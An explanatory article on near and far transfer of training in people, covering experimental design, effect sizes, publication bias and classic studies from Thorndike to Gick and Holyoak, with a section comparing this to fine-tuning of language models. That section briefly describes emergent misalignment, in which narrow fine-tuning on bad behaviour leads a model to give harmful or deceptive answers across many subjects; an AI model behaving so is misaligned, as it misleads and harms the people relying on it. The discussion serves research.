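# Near and far transfer of training in people, the measured effects of character education, and the comparison with narrow fine-tuning of language models

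## What are near and far transfer, and how are they measured?

Transfer of learning is the effect that training on one task has on performance or conduct in another. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give the example of car drivers, who learn to drive a truck more quickly than people who have never driven. Schools depend on transfer because pupils mostly do exercises to prepare for doing something else later. Transfer can also impair performance, which Perkins and Salomon call negative transfer. For example, people learning a foreign language tend to carry over the word order of their own.

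Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since 1901, mostly with skills such as memory and reasoning. Educators have a similar question about whether honesty and self-control will last after the lesson, as they hope. Since 2025 the question has also come up for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because training a model on one narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour on tasks that look unrelated.

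### Near and far

Near transfer is transfer to tasks that share most of their content and procedure with the trained one, and far transfer is transfer to tasks that share little with it. A woman who has played club chess for ten years can look at a position from a real game for a few seconds and then put far more of the pieces back on an empty board than a beginner can. The usual explanation is that she has stored many familiar groupings of pieces, called chunks, so she has to remember only a few groupings where the beginner has to remember twenty separate pieces. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, estimate that an expert player has stored tens of thousands of chunks. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, found that among rated players, the largest chunks were bigger in the stronger players.

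For this woman, remembering a new chess position is hardly transfer. Draughts requires more transfer, because the board is the same and some habits of looking may help, but the groupings she has learned are of chess pieces. Remembering a shopping list would be far transfer. Patterns of bishops and pawns don't help anyone remember eggs and washing powder, so chess could improve her memory for shopping lists only by strengthening something more general. Evidence on chess experts suggests that it doesn't. The editorial *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* describes experiments in which experts and novices held chessboards, faces or scenes in mind for a short time, and the experts did better only with the chessboards.

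How similar two tasks look can be a poor guide to whether training will transfer between them. *Skilled Memory*, a laboratory report from the early 1980s, describes a man known as SF who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 250 hours over two years and went from 7 digits to about 80. With letters he fell back to about seven items, according to the National Academies, even though the procedure was identical and no material seems closer to digits. He had learned to store digits using things he already knew, and this method did not fit letters. The result is roughly what one would expect on the identical elements theory, the view that training carries over only as far as two tasks share the same components. However, nobody can identify those components just from how the tasks look.

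Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, tried to replace the single scale from near to far with nine dimensions. Three concern the content of what people learn: whether it is a fixed routine or a general principle, whether the researcher measures speed, accuracy or approach, and whether people must notice unprompted that the old lesson applies. The other six concern context. Suppose a child in a school chess club learns to consider the opponent's reply before moving. The table shows how a later test of that habit could be close to the lesson or far from it.

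| Dimension of context | Close to the lesson | Far from the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | A different chess opening | A quarrel over pocket money |
| Physical setting | The same classroom | The kitchen at home |
| Time | The same afternoon | Two years later |
| Purpose | Another club exercise | A decision that matters to the child |
| Social setting | One opponent, as in the club | A large group |
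| Modality | Pieces on a board | A spoken discussion |

A result can be near on some of these dimensions and far on others. For someone trained in chess, a chess test two years later in another town is far in time and place but near in subject. Barnett and Ceci conclude that people who argue about far transfer are often comparing different things, and that estimating one effect size for all far transfer is a mistake. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, still pool far-transfer results. This is partly justified because they check whether results from different programmes and age groups differ by more than chance would produce, but that check does not cover combinations of distance that nobody has tested.

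Researchers classify the same result differently. Sala and colleagues count memory tests as near transfer when the training was in working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. Masurovsky (2020), in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, counts a comprehensive test of working memory as far transfer, and knows of no official method for deciding. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* counts a task as far if it shares no overt strategy with the training. Perkins and Salomon mention puzzles with the same logical structure but quite different stories, and leave open which kind of transfer these test. The label matters because near transfer is "uncontested" and far transfer is not, according to *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training*. Relabeling a test from near to far can therefore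 make an ordinary finding look remarkable without any change in the data.

### Skills and dispositions

A skill is what a person or model can do, and a disposition is what they tend to do when they could do otherwise. Telling the truth is a disposition, since nearly everyone who tells it could have lied. Perkins and Salomon describe a pupil who uses correct grammar in an English test but not in everyday speech. The pupil has the skill, but the tendency to use it has not carried over to everyday speech.

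Skills and traits such as honesty need different tests. To measure a skill, a researcher asks people to do their best and assumes that they try. This doesn't work for honesty, because a dishonest person who does their best will look honest. The researcher has to give people a chance to cheat, preferably when they believe nobody is watching, and count how many do. Questionnaires are cheaper and far more common, but a pupil who has just had twenty lessons on honesty knows which answers look honest.

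The line is slightly blurred. Perkins and Salomon describe a computer program that taught pupils to read more strategically, and the pupils also wrote better afterwards. They suggest that the pupils had picked up a tendency to monitor themselves, a disposition that shows up as better performance.

### The standard trial

Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of general cognitive ability, according to Sala and Gobet. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Chess may make people cleverer, or cleverer people may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. Researchers run trials to separate these two explanations.

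Researchers first test everyone on the trained task and on other tasks at various distances from it. They then randomly assign people to a training group or a control group, so that any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance. The training runs for some weeks or months, and then everyone is tested again. Researchers need the control group because people improve even without the training. Children grow older, and almost everyone does better on a test the second time.

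A passive control group carries on as usual or does something that is plainly not training, such as watching educational films. An active control group does something as engaging as the training, so that the effects of expectation and attention are not mistaken for effects of the training itself. In the strictest version, the control activity differs from the training in only one respect. Masurovsky cites a game designed to train people to do two tasks at once, for which the controls played the same game with one task. More often, the controls play a different game for the same number of hours. Of the 19 trials with healthy older adults that Masurovsky reviewed, 9 had an active control group, all of this less strict kind, and only 4 measured what the participants expected.

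Participants' expectations can distort measurements of transfer. Masurovsky describes an experiment that recruited people with two advertisements, one for a study of brain training and cognitive enhancement and the other just for a study. The two groups were equally intelligent and did equally well at the training, but those who had answered the brain-training advertisement scored higher on the cognitive tests afterwards.

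### Effect sizes

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size g is the difference in gains divided by the pooled standard deviation:

g = (gain of trained group − gain of control group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spreads of the two groups. With groups of equal size, one squares the two standard deviations, averages the squares and takes the square root. (Strictly, g also includes a small correction that lowers it by about 2% when there are 20 people in each group, and by less in bigger trials.)

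Suppose that 100 children take a reasoning course and 100 others take a drawing course. The reasoning group's average score rises from 50 to 56, a gain of 6 points, and the drawing group's rises from 50 to 53.6, a gain of 3.6. The standard deviations of the scores are 9.8 and 10.2, which pool to 10, so g = (6 − 3.6) ÷ 10 = 0.24. If pre-test and post-test scores correlate at 0.8, gains vary less from child to child than scores do, and dividing by the standard deviation of the gains instead gives 0.38 for the same trial.

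An effect of 0.24 standard deviations moves the middle child in the trained group from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 59th, assuming scores follow a bell-shaped curve. A randomly chosen trained child will score higher than a randomly chosen control child about 57% of the time. An effect of this size is worth having if the training is cheap, but it is too small to notice in a single child.

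The measured effect of training can depend more on the choice of control group than on the training itself. Sala and Gobet found that music lessons raised children's scores on non-musical tests by 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive controls, but by 0.03 compared with active ones. For the effect of working memory training on far-transfer tests, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05.

But an active control can also distort the comparison if it trains the skill being tested. In a larger analysis of music lessons in 2020, Sala and Gobet again found a small overall effect (0.184) that nearly vanished against active controls. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and found that some control children had practised with the sounds of words and were then tested on them. The test therefore measured near transfer for these children but far transfer for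 the music pupils, so the music lessons could have had an effect even if both groups did equally well. When Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, the overall effect rose only slightly, to 0.208, but the type of control group no longer made a statistically significant difference. The difference may have lost significance only because there was less data, but their objection to the original comparison still seems right.

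### Small trials and publication bias

Most training trials are small. Sala and colleagues found a median of about 20 people per group, and calculated that the true effect must be about 0.9 for a trial of that size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 20 people per group, chance typically moves the measured effect up or down by about 0.32, and a result has to reach about twice that, or 0.64, to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly 0.64, half of all trials would fall short by chance, and it has to be near 0.9 for four trials in five to reach significance. An effect of 0.9 would lift the median person to about the 82nd percentile, which is a lot to expect from a few weeks of computer training. A trial needs about 175 people per group to detect a true effect of 0.30 equally reliably, and by the same arithmetic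 about 270 per group to detect 0.24.

Adjusting for pre-test scores makes effects easier to detect. If pre-test and post-test scores correlate at 0.7, a study that makes this adjustment can detect an effect of about 0.63 with 20 people per group. School trials often assign whole classes to a programme, which makes effects harder to detect. Pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other, so a hundred pupils in four classes provide less information than a hundred pupils assigned individually.

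Small trials are most misleading when combined with publication bias, the inflation of average effects that occurs when studies with null results go unpublished. If a programme has a true effect of 0.24 and many teams test it with 20 people per group, about one team in ten will get a significant result, and each of those teams will report an effect of at least 0.64. If journals publish only these results, the average published effect will be more than two and a half times the true effect. If the programme does nothing, one team in forty will still find a significant benefit.

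A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, does not remove this bias by itself, because it pools published results. But it can help analysts detect missing studies. The results of small trials should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so if the low ones are missing, they probably went unpublished. Analysts can then estimate what the average would have been with the missing trials included, though the estimate depends on assumptions about which ones are missing. Sala and colleagues infer that most significant results in cognitive training are false positives. This inference is somewhat stronger than the arithmetic supports, because small true effects inflated by chance would look much the same, and they grant that weak studies do not prove the true effect is zero.

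### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is in a text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. The program predicts the next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual word slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the model can write and answer questions on most subjects. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, perhaps a few thousand questions with the answers that the developer wants. It changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so training on one subject can affect the model's answers on another.

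To find out whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour outside the training subject, researchers test it on other subjects. They might fine-tune a model on tax questions, ask it about cooking, history or its own aims, and compare its answers with those it gave before. The counterpart of an active control is a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on harmless examples in the same format. Both copies start out identical, so random assignment is unnecessary. Evaluations of models can also measure either skill or disposition. An arithmetic test measures what the model can do, while a question that it could answer either truthfully or falsely measures what it tends to do. Researchers usually report a disposition as the percentage of answers that show it. They call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful or deceptive answers across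 many subjects.

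## What did the first transfer experiments find?

In the nineteenth century, many teachers defended Latin and geometry by arguing that these subjects strengthen the mind in general, a doctrine called formal discipline. They expected a boy who would never speak Latin to reason better about law or business for having learned it. *Formal Discipline* (Bennett, 1907) describes the underlying idea as mental power that a person can turn to any problem. John Locke and others had developed the doctrine into an educational theory in the seventeenth century, and it was useful to defenders of the classics once scholars and officials had stopped working in Latin.

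The claims went beyond intellect. Joseph Payne, an English writer on teaching, thought arithmetic gave pupils habits of attention and accuracy, and also taught them to take satisfaction in truth. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike went through about fifty textbooks in 1903 and found few that doubted such claims, though hardly anyone had tested them.

### James's memory test

William James, the Harvard philosopher and psychologist, tried a test, mostly on himself. For his *Principles of Psychology* (1890), he learned 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo, which took him about 132 minutes spread over eight days. He then spent 38 days learning the first book of *Paradise Lost*, at twenty-odd minutes a day. When he went back to Hugo's poem, the next 158 lines took him about 151 minutes, or 57 seconds a line compared with 50 before.

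James had been tired from other work during the second round, so he persuaded four other people to try something similar. Two of them learned verse faster after the training, by about 9% and 18%, while the other two hardly changed. James objected that the two who improved had spent fifteen or sixteen days on the test verse, long enough to get better at that verse in particular. The objection is fair, but an experiment with five people and no control group cannot rule out a modest benefit.

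James believed that the brain's ability to retain things is fixed, and that people who seem to improve their memory have found better methods. A clergyman wrote to James that learning an hour-long sermon had once taken him three or four days and now took one slow reading. He had stopped learning it sentence by sentence and instead took in the idea of the whole, then its main divisions, then the smaller ones.

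In 1911 the British researcher W. G. Sleight ran a trial with a control group, which James had lacked. Three groups of schoolgirls aged about twelve practised memorising poetry, tables or the gist of prose passages for twelve hours over six weeks, and a fourth group did not practise. On ten memory tests, the three practised groups beat the unpractised one by an average of 9, 5 and 10 points. Simply taking the tests repeatedly raised scores by about 52 points.

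### Estimating areas

Thorndike and his colleague Robert Woodworth published the best-known early experiments in three short articles in 1901. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, each person first estimated the areas of about 125 pieces of paper in various shapes, with a card in view that showed squares of 1, 25 and 100 sq. cm. In training, they made one to two thousand guesses at the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 sq. cm., looking at the true figure and recording the error after each guess. They then judged the original pieces again, without seeing the answers.

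Thirteen of the test pieces were rectangles of the same shape as the training ones. Another 27 were triangles, circles and irregular figures within the same range of sizes. The table gives the average errors in square centimetres.

| Person | Rectangles, before and after | Other shapes, before and after | Training rectangles, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 9.0 → 6.0 | 15.8 → 11.1 | 2.3 |
| Be. | 21.9 → 6.4 | 28.0 → 5.2 | 3.1 |
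| Br. | 24.2 → 14.7 | 22.5 → 18.7 | 3.3 |
| J. W. | 7.7 → 8.6 | about 12 → 21.0 | about 1.5 |
| W. | 11.6 → about 3 | 17.0 → 20.0 | about 4 |
| E. B. | 9.8 → 4.1 | 10.5 → 7.9 | 0.4 |

Across the six people, the average error on rectangles fell by half, from about 14 to 7 sq. cm. On the other shapes it fell by only a fifth, from about 18 to 14, and one person, Be., accounts for all of that drop. Without Be., the average error on other shapes was 15.6 before the training and 15.7 after it. According to Thorndike and Woodworth, Be. had learned to allow for a constant error, such as always guessing too low, a correction that works as well on a triangle as on a rectangle.

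Even on rectangles, people did much worse in the retest than at the end of training, when their average error was about 2.4 sq. cm. The shape and sizes were the same, but during training they saw the right answer after every guess. Part of what they had learned evidently depended on this feedback.

In the second article, Thorndike and Woodworth used tests that were less like the training. Improvement in judging areas generally shrank as the test pieces differed more from the training pieces in size or shape, though the very largest pieces were an exception. Two people practised judging lines of half an inch to an inch and a half until they had cut their errors by about three-quarters. On lines of 6 to 12 inches, one of them then did exactly as well as before, and the other's total error rose from 7.5 inches to 11. Practice with weights transferred better, at least for W., who trained on plain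 weights and then judged objects such as a cup and a pack of cards. His average error on these objects fell from 47 grams to 18, but T.'s fell only from 22.6 to 19.9.

Thorndike and Woodworth describe a woman, N., who began with hardly any idea of how big a square centimetre is. After she looked at four sample areas for two minutes, her average error on four small test shapes fell from 22.7 sq. cm. to 8.8. A further 28 rounds of training reduced it only to 6.0. Most of her improvement therefore came from learning the size of a square centimetre, which applies to any shape.

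Thorndike and Woodworth argue that if the training had strengthened a general power of discrimination, everyone should have improved fairly evenly, since everyone followed the same plan. But a general power might grow faster in some people than in others, and a test with only one or two dozen items gives uneven results by chance. The specific causes they identified, such as Be.'s correction and N.'s idea of a square centimetre, are better evidence against a general power.

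### Neighbouring sizes

They also examined the training itself to see whether "estimating areas" was a single ability. If it was, a person who judged 42 sq. cm. well should have judged 41 about equally well. But one person's typical error was 3.1 at 42 sq. cm. and 6.2 at 41.

With only ten guesses at each size, one such jump could easily be luck. Thorndike and Woodworth worked out how far the errors at neighbouring sizes should differ by chance, and counted the differences more than twice that large. This person had 7 such differences in 90 comparisons, where chance would produce about 4. The probability of getting at least 7 by luck was about one in eight, so this is weak evidence. But in four of the six such sets of guesses they examined, the probability was below one in 300. They concluded that a person can master one size without mastering the next.

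This calculation probably overstates the case. An unusually bad result at 66 sq. cm. produces two jumps, one between 65 and 66 and another between 66 and 67, so the comparisons are not independent. With only ten guesses, a single wild one can also greatly inflate the error at one size. Some of the jumps may still be real, particularly in the set where nine differences were more than three and a half times what chance would typically produce. But they show only that people knew some sizes better than others, and people could have improved generally as well.

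### Marking words

The third article is about attention to detail, which schools were especially keen to train. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this practice, Thorndike and Woodworth tested them on marking words with other pairs of letters, marking misspelled words and finding the letter A among 500 capitals. Speed carried over better than accuracy. Accuracy improved most for words with *s* and *p* or with *e* and *r*, on pages of the same style as in training. Each of these pairs shares a letter with the trained pair.

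Other people practised marking verbs. W. (presumably Woodworth) spent about 250 minutes on English verbs, and cut his time from 617 seconds to 431 and his errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, he was then about 4% faster than before the training but made 50 errors instead of 15. After 90 minutes of practice with verbs, T. was 3% faster on other parts of speech and made 4 errors instead of 15.

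Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three of the tests twice to a very small control group of eight people, who had no training in between. These people got 5%, 9% and 14% faster, so the small gains in speed by W. and T. look like the effect of a second attempt alone. The untrained people also missed 78 words the second time, up from 58. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that the pages differed in difficulty, warned against taking individual records too seriously, and called the experiments "rough".

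### The theory of identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one activity improves another only when the two have identical elements. In their view, words such as "attention" and "accuracy" are labels for many separate habits, and a person can improve some of them without the others. Thorndike gave the example of addition, which helps with multiplication because multiplying large numbers partly consists of adding.

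If the theory is right, transfer should shrink as two tasks share less, and disappear when they share nothing. Two people who do the same training may also transfer different amounts, because they pick up different habits from it. A habit that suits the first task but not the second can hurt performance on the second. The 1901 results fit all of these predictions reasonably well.

It is hard to say what counts as an element. Thorndike included ideas about aims, methods and general principles, as well as simple facts and movements. He defined two mental processes as identical if they involve the same action of brain cells, which nobody could observe. The definition is so broad that researchers can explain almost any transfer afterwards by finding something the two tasks share. The theory can be tested only if someone lists the elements beforehand, which later psychologists tried to do by writing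 them as rules.

Critics attacked Thorndike's view as too narrow. The National Association of Scholars' *Charles Murray and Progressive Education* quotes Alexander Meiklejohn, then dean of Brown University, who in 1909 ridiculed the idea that mental training is so specific. Some claims in the 1901 articles are easy to ridicule, such as the claim that every change in the material, however slight, has an effect. But Thorndike did not deny that learning one thing helps with another, only that it does so by strengthening a general faculty.

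Thorndike and Woodworth use the word "function" for anything that a person does better or worse, and their examples include spelling, multiplication, chess playing, reasoning and morality. But they trained people to judge sizes and mark words, so their experiments don't directly show whether a child who learns to be honest in one situation will be honest in another. Under their theory, we would expect this only if the situations have something in common.

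They also admit that they measured how well people did on a second task, not how fast they could learn it. Someone trained on rectangles might be no better at triangles on the first attempt but still improve faster with practice. Their experiments could not have detected this, and researchers did not properly test the ability to learn until much later.

### Correlation and training

Thorndike and Woodworth thought there was a neater way to settle the question, without training anybody. If getting better at multiplication makes people better at noticing misspellings, then people who are good at multiplication should tend to be good at noticing misspellings. They saw that such a correlation would not prove transfer, because some people may be born with more of both abilities. The high test scores of chess players don't prove transfer for the same reason.

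They were less careful about the reverse inference, and took the absence of a correlation between two abilities to show that improving one does not improve the other. They cited a colleague, Naomi Norsworthy, who had found no correlation between accuracy in multiplication and accuracy in noticing misspelled words.

A worked example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that multiplication and proofreading are unrelated to begin with, and that half of a large group then takes a multiplication course. It raises their multiplication by one standard deviation and their proofreading by 0.2, so there is real transfer. The course adds 0.25 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores vary together. (The 0.25 is there because half the group took the course, and ½ × ½ = ¼.) The standard deviations across the whole group are now about 1.12 and 1.00, so

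correlation = 0.05 ÷ (1.12 × 1.00) ≈ 0.04

A researcher would need to test about 4,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and couldn't distinguish it from zero with a single class of students.

Other things can hide the link too. If everyone has had the same amount of practice at multiplication, differences between people reflect something other than practice. If those who practise arithmetic read less as a result, the loss may cancel the benefit. Inaccurate tests also push correlations towards zero. The British psychologist Charles Spearman corrected for such errors in 1904 and reported some rather high correlations between schoolchildren's general intelligence and their ability to tell apart sounds, sights and touches. So a missing correlation is evidence against large and widespread transfer, but it is little help in judging small effects, which only a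 training experiment can measure.

### Teaching a principle

The psychologist Charles Judd disagreed with Thorndike. He thought transfer depends less on what two tasks have in common than on whether the learner has understood a general principle. In 1908 he reported an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target was not where it appeared to be. Some of the boys first learned the theory of refraction, which explains this, and the others just practised.

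With the target twelve inches under water, both groups did about equally well, because all the boys had to learn to throw the dart. Judd then reduced the depth to four inches. The boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the untaught boys kept making large errors. This result is consistent with understanding carrying over, but Judd did not report how many boys took part or what they scored.

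Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tested the same idea in 1941 with 90 boys of about fourteen. They used an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. A control group received no explanation, a second group read a short account of refraction, and a third read the same account with an added sentence about how the target's apparent position shifts more in deeper water. Each boy shot until he had hit the target three times in a row, first with it six inches underwater and then with it two inches underwater.

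| Group | Shots needed at six inches | Shots needed at two inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Explanation | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Explanation with extra sentence | 7.7 | 4.6 |

At two inches, the boys given the fullest explanation outperformed the control group by about 0.6 standard deviations, a difference that chance would seldom produce with groups of 30. Hendrickson and Schroeder took this as confirmation that theory helps transfer. However, the explanation had already helped at six inches, and all three groups then improved by the same amount, about 3.1 shots. The explanation improved performance at both depths, but there is little sign that it increased transfer between them. Judd had found no difference at first and a large one after the depth changed, and this experiment did not reproduce that pattern.

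Both experiments fit Thorndike's theory, because he had counted general principles among his elements five years before Judd's report. On his view, the shared element is the idea that the target is not where it seems to be. But the experiments count against the narrower belief that only a task's surface details matter, and they suggest that how a teacher presents a subject affects whether pupils can use it elsewhere.

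Two studies from the same years support the same conclusion. They tested neatness, which is closer to a disposition than anything Thorndike and Woodworth tested. In 1905 Squire found that pupils who had learned to write neat arithmetic papers did not write neater papers in language and spelling. In 1908 Ruediger studied teaching that presented neatness as an ideal and applied it in one subject. He reported that the ideal seemed to carry over to other subjects to some extent.

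### School subjects and reasoning

In 1924 Thorndike returned to the original question of whether some school subjects train the mind better than others. He gave high-school pupils intelligence tests at the beginning and end of a year and compared the gains of those who had taken different subjects, adjusting for the tendency of abler pupils to gain more whatever they study. A second study covered another 5,000 pupils. The table shows the relative gains in test points associated with each group of subjects.

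| Subjects | 1922–23 | 1925–26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, trigonometry | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.99 |
| Civics, economics, psychology, sociology | 0.27 | 5.50 | 2.89 |
| Chemistry, physics, general science | 2.64 | 2.77 | 2.71 |
| Arithmetic, bookkeeping | 2.92 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Physical training | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Latin, French | 1.64 | −0.07 | 0.79 |
| Cooking, sewing, stenography | −0.47 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
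| Biology, agriculture and related subjects | −0.90 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Dramatic art | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

Geometry did hardly better than bookkeeping, and Latin and French did no better than physical training. Several of the figures are also unstable, so the exact order means little. Civics and related subjects, for example, went from nearly the bottom of the academic subjects to the top of the whole list in three years. Thorndike concluded that the pupil's ability at the start mattered far more than the choice of subjects. People had credited Greek and Latin with making good thinkers because good thinkers had once studied them.

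Pupils had not been assigned to their subjects at random, which is normally a serious weakness but probably strengthens Thorndike's case here. If his allowance for ability was incomplete, the subjects that able pupils chose would have looked more effective than they were, yet these subjects still came out only about three points ahead of cooking. The study cannot show whether school improves reasoning as a whole, because almost every pupil was studying something. If all subjects helped equally, the differences between them would be zero.

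*Thorndike 1874 1949 experimental rigour* (Clark, 2012) describes a more recent test by Haag and Stern, who found that learning Latin did not raise pupils' IQ or their grades in German or mathematics. Pupils who had learned Latin also found a modern Romance language harder to learn than pupils who had first learned another Romance language. They tended to leave out prepositions, because Latin often uses word endings where modern Romance languages use prepositions.

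## When do people carry a method from one problem to another?

In the 1980s the psychologists Mark Singley and John Anderson tried to count Thorndike's elements by writing a skill out as a list of rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is somewhere else, move the cursor to the word." On their account, the amount of transfer to a new task equals the share of that task's rules that the person already knows.

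### Counting rules in text editors

Suppose a person needs 20 rules to use text editor A and 25 to use editor B, and 15 of the rules are the same. The shared rules deal with finding the next correction on a marked-up page, deciding what it requires and moving the cursor there. The rest deal with particular keys. Someone who knows A has to learn only 10 new rules for B, so

predicted saving = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

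At three minutes a rule, editor B takes 75 minutes to learn from scratch and 30 minutes after editor A, a saving of 60%. Someone who moves from B to A saves 75% of the learning time, because only five of A's 20 rules are new to them. The calculation assumes that all rules are equally hard to learn and that old rules don't interfere with new ones. The second assumption is doubtful, since a person used to deleting words with one key will probably keep pressing it in an editor where it does something else.

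According to the National Academies, Singley and Anderson taught people three real text editors in different orders and wrote 107 rules that could simulate editing in all three. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) describes a similar test with two editors that differed only in whether the user gave the verb first (delete, then word) or the noun first. A rule-based model predicted the training times.

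The count still depends on how finely the researcher divides the task. A later theory splits the rules into smaller steps that many tasks can share, and it fits the text-editor results better than Singley and Anderson's own version.

A rule also works in only one direction, from condition to action. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes an experiment in which some people practised working out what code in the programming language LISP would produce, and others practised writing code to produce a given result. Each group became much better at the task it had practised than at the reverse. A second team found the same imbalance, but also found that practising one task helped somewhat with the other, so people evidently learn something about the code besides one-way rules.

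### The runner's digits

The same account fits SF, who learned to recall about 80 digits but still only about seven letters. His trainer, Anders Ericsson, identifies him in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as Steve Faloon, a psychology undergraduate with test scores typical of his university. Faloon was a serious runner, and he memorized digits as running times. A runner can remember 3, 4, 9, 2 as one time, 3 minutes 49.2 seconds for a mile.

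Chase and Ericsson, in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, attribute his progress to steady refinements of this code and of the hierarchy in which he arranged the groups for retrieval. The code did not help him remember letters, but it did help with other digit tasks, on which he equalled people who had trained their memories all their lives, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). Chase and Ericsson also note that experts in mental arithmetic can repeat two or three times as many digits as other people, as a side effect of their skill.

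### A fortress and a tumour

Faloon knew when to use his method because the experimenter read him digits and asked him to repeat them. Most new problems don't come with such a clear cue. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people can use a method that they first encountered in a story about something else.

Students in one study had to work out how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour without operating. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they passed through, and weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so the general sends small groups down many roads at once.

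Others read a story in which the general also sends small groups down every road, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see. Students who got the hint were told only that an earlier story might help, not how. The table includes both partial and complete versions of the solution.

| What students read first | Hint | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 50 | 8% |
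| Parade story | Yes | 45 | 49% |
| Fortress story | Yes | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story, memorised with two unrelated stories | No | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story, memorised with two unrelated stories | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story, memorised alone | No | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students | After a hint | 17 | 76% |

The students who memorised three stories remembered the fortress story equally well with or without the hint, recalling about 33 of its 43 statements. So the 12 who failed without a hint remembered the method, and most of them could probably have used it, but they did not notice that it applied. The 20% success rate without a hint (3 of 15) is probably too high, because two of the three successful students gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. The groups were tiny, but chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one between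 3 of 15 and 11 of 12. *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* (Bauernschmidt) later found the same benefit from a hint. Pedone (2001) puts the usual success rates across Gick and Holyoak's experiments at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

Other students noticed the likeness but still couldn't use it. One, who had read a version in which the general finds a single unguarded road, worked out that the doctor needed one open route to the tumour. She couldn't think of one, although the tumour was in the stomach and the gullet leads there. The general in the parade story does exactly what the general at the fortress does, but his problem is less like the doctor's, and fewer students could use his solution even with a hint.

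People who thought of the method themselves didn't always transfer it either. In another experiment, students read the general's problem without its solution and suggested their own. Of the 22 who thought of sending small groups down different roads, 9 solved the tumour problem, even though the instructions suggested using their earlier ideas. Gick and Holyoak point out that these students had about three ideas each, on average, for the fortress and may not have tried every one on the tumour.

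A story could also hinder students. Only 2% of those given the fortress story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those given no story. The problem appeared to rule out surgery, but 8 out of 10 students proposed some form of it when the general in the story dug a tunnel instead, as did 5 out of 10 students given no story.

### Arithmetic in markets and schools

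Gick and Holyoak gave people a few minutes with an unfamiliar method, whereas Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied children in India who had used arithmetic for years (*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, *Nature*, 2025). Researchers posed as customers and bought odd quantities from 201 children working in the markets of Kolkata. A typical purchase was 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15. The child had to work out 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, and then the change from a 200-rupee note.

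At least 95% of the children got each of three purchases right by their second try, and most did the sums in their heads. But on a standard school test, only 54% could subtract two-digit numbers, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Scores were lower when similar problems were read aloud, with 43% solving the subtractions and 3% the division.

The researchers repeated the study in Delhi and added pupils from nearby schools who had little or no experience of selling. These pupils played shopkeeper in a pretend market. The table combines two rounds of the Delhi research.

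| Task | Working children | School pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Three market sales, right by the second try | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division without a context | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about shopping, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

The pupils had paper and no time limit for the market problems, which inflated their scores. In the later round, with a time limit and no paper, only 10% gave the correct change.

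The working children's skill also declined gradually as problems moved away from their own stall. When researchers in Delhi described an imaginary sale of the child's own goods at the usual price, 96% got it right. With a new price, 88% did, with a second item 69%, and with two items sold in an unfamiliar way (by the piece instead of by weight, for example) 61%. The share using pen and paper rose from 4% with their own goods to 58% when the problem had no context. At the stall, many simplified a sum such as 11 × 43 by taking 10 × 43 and adding 43. Banerjee and colleagues think the children were abandoning a method that worked for a school method they had never properly learned.

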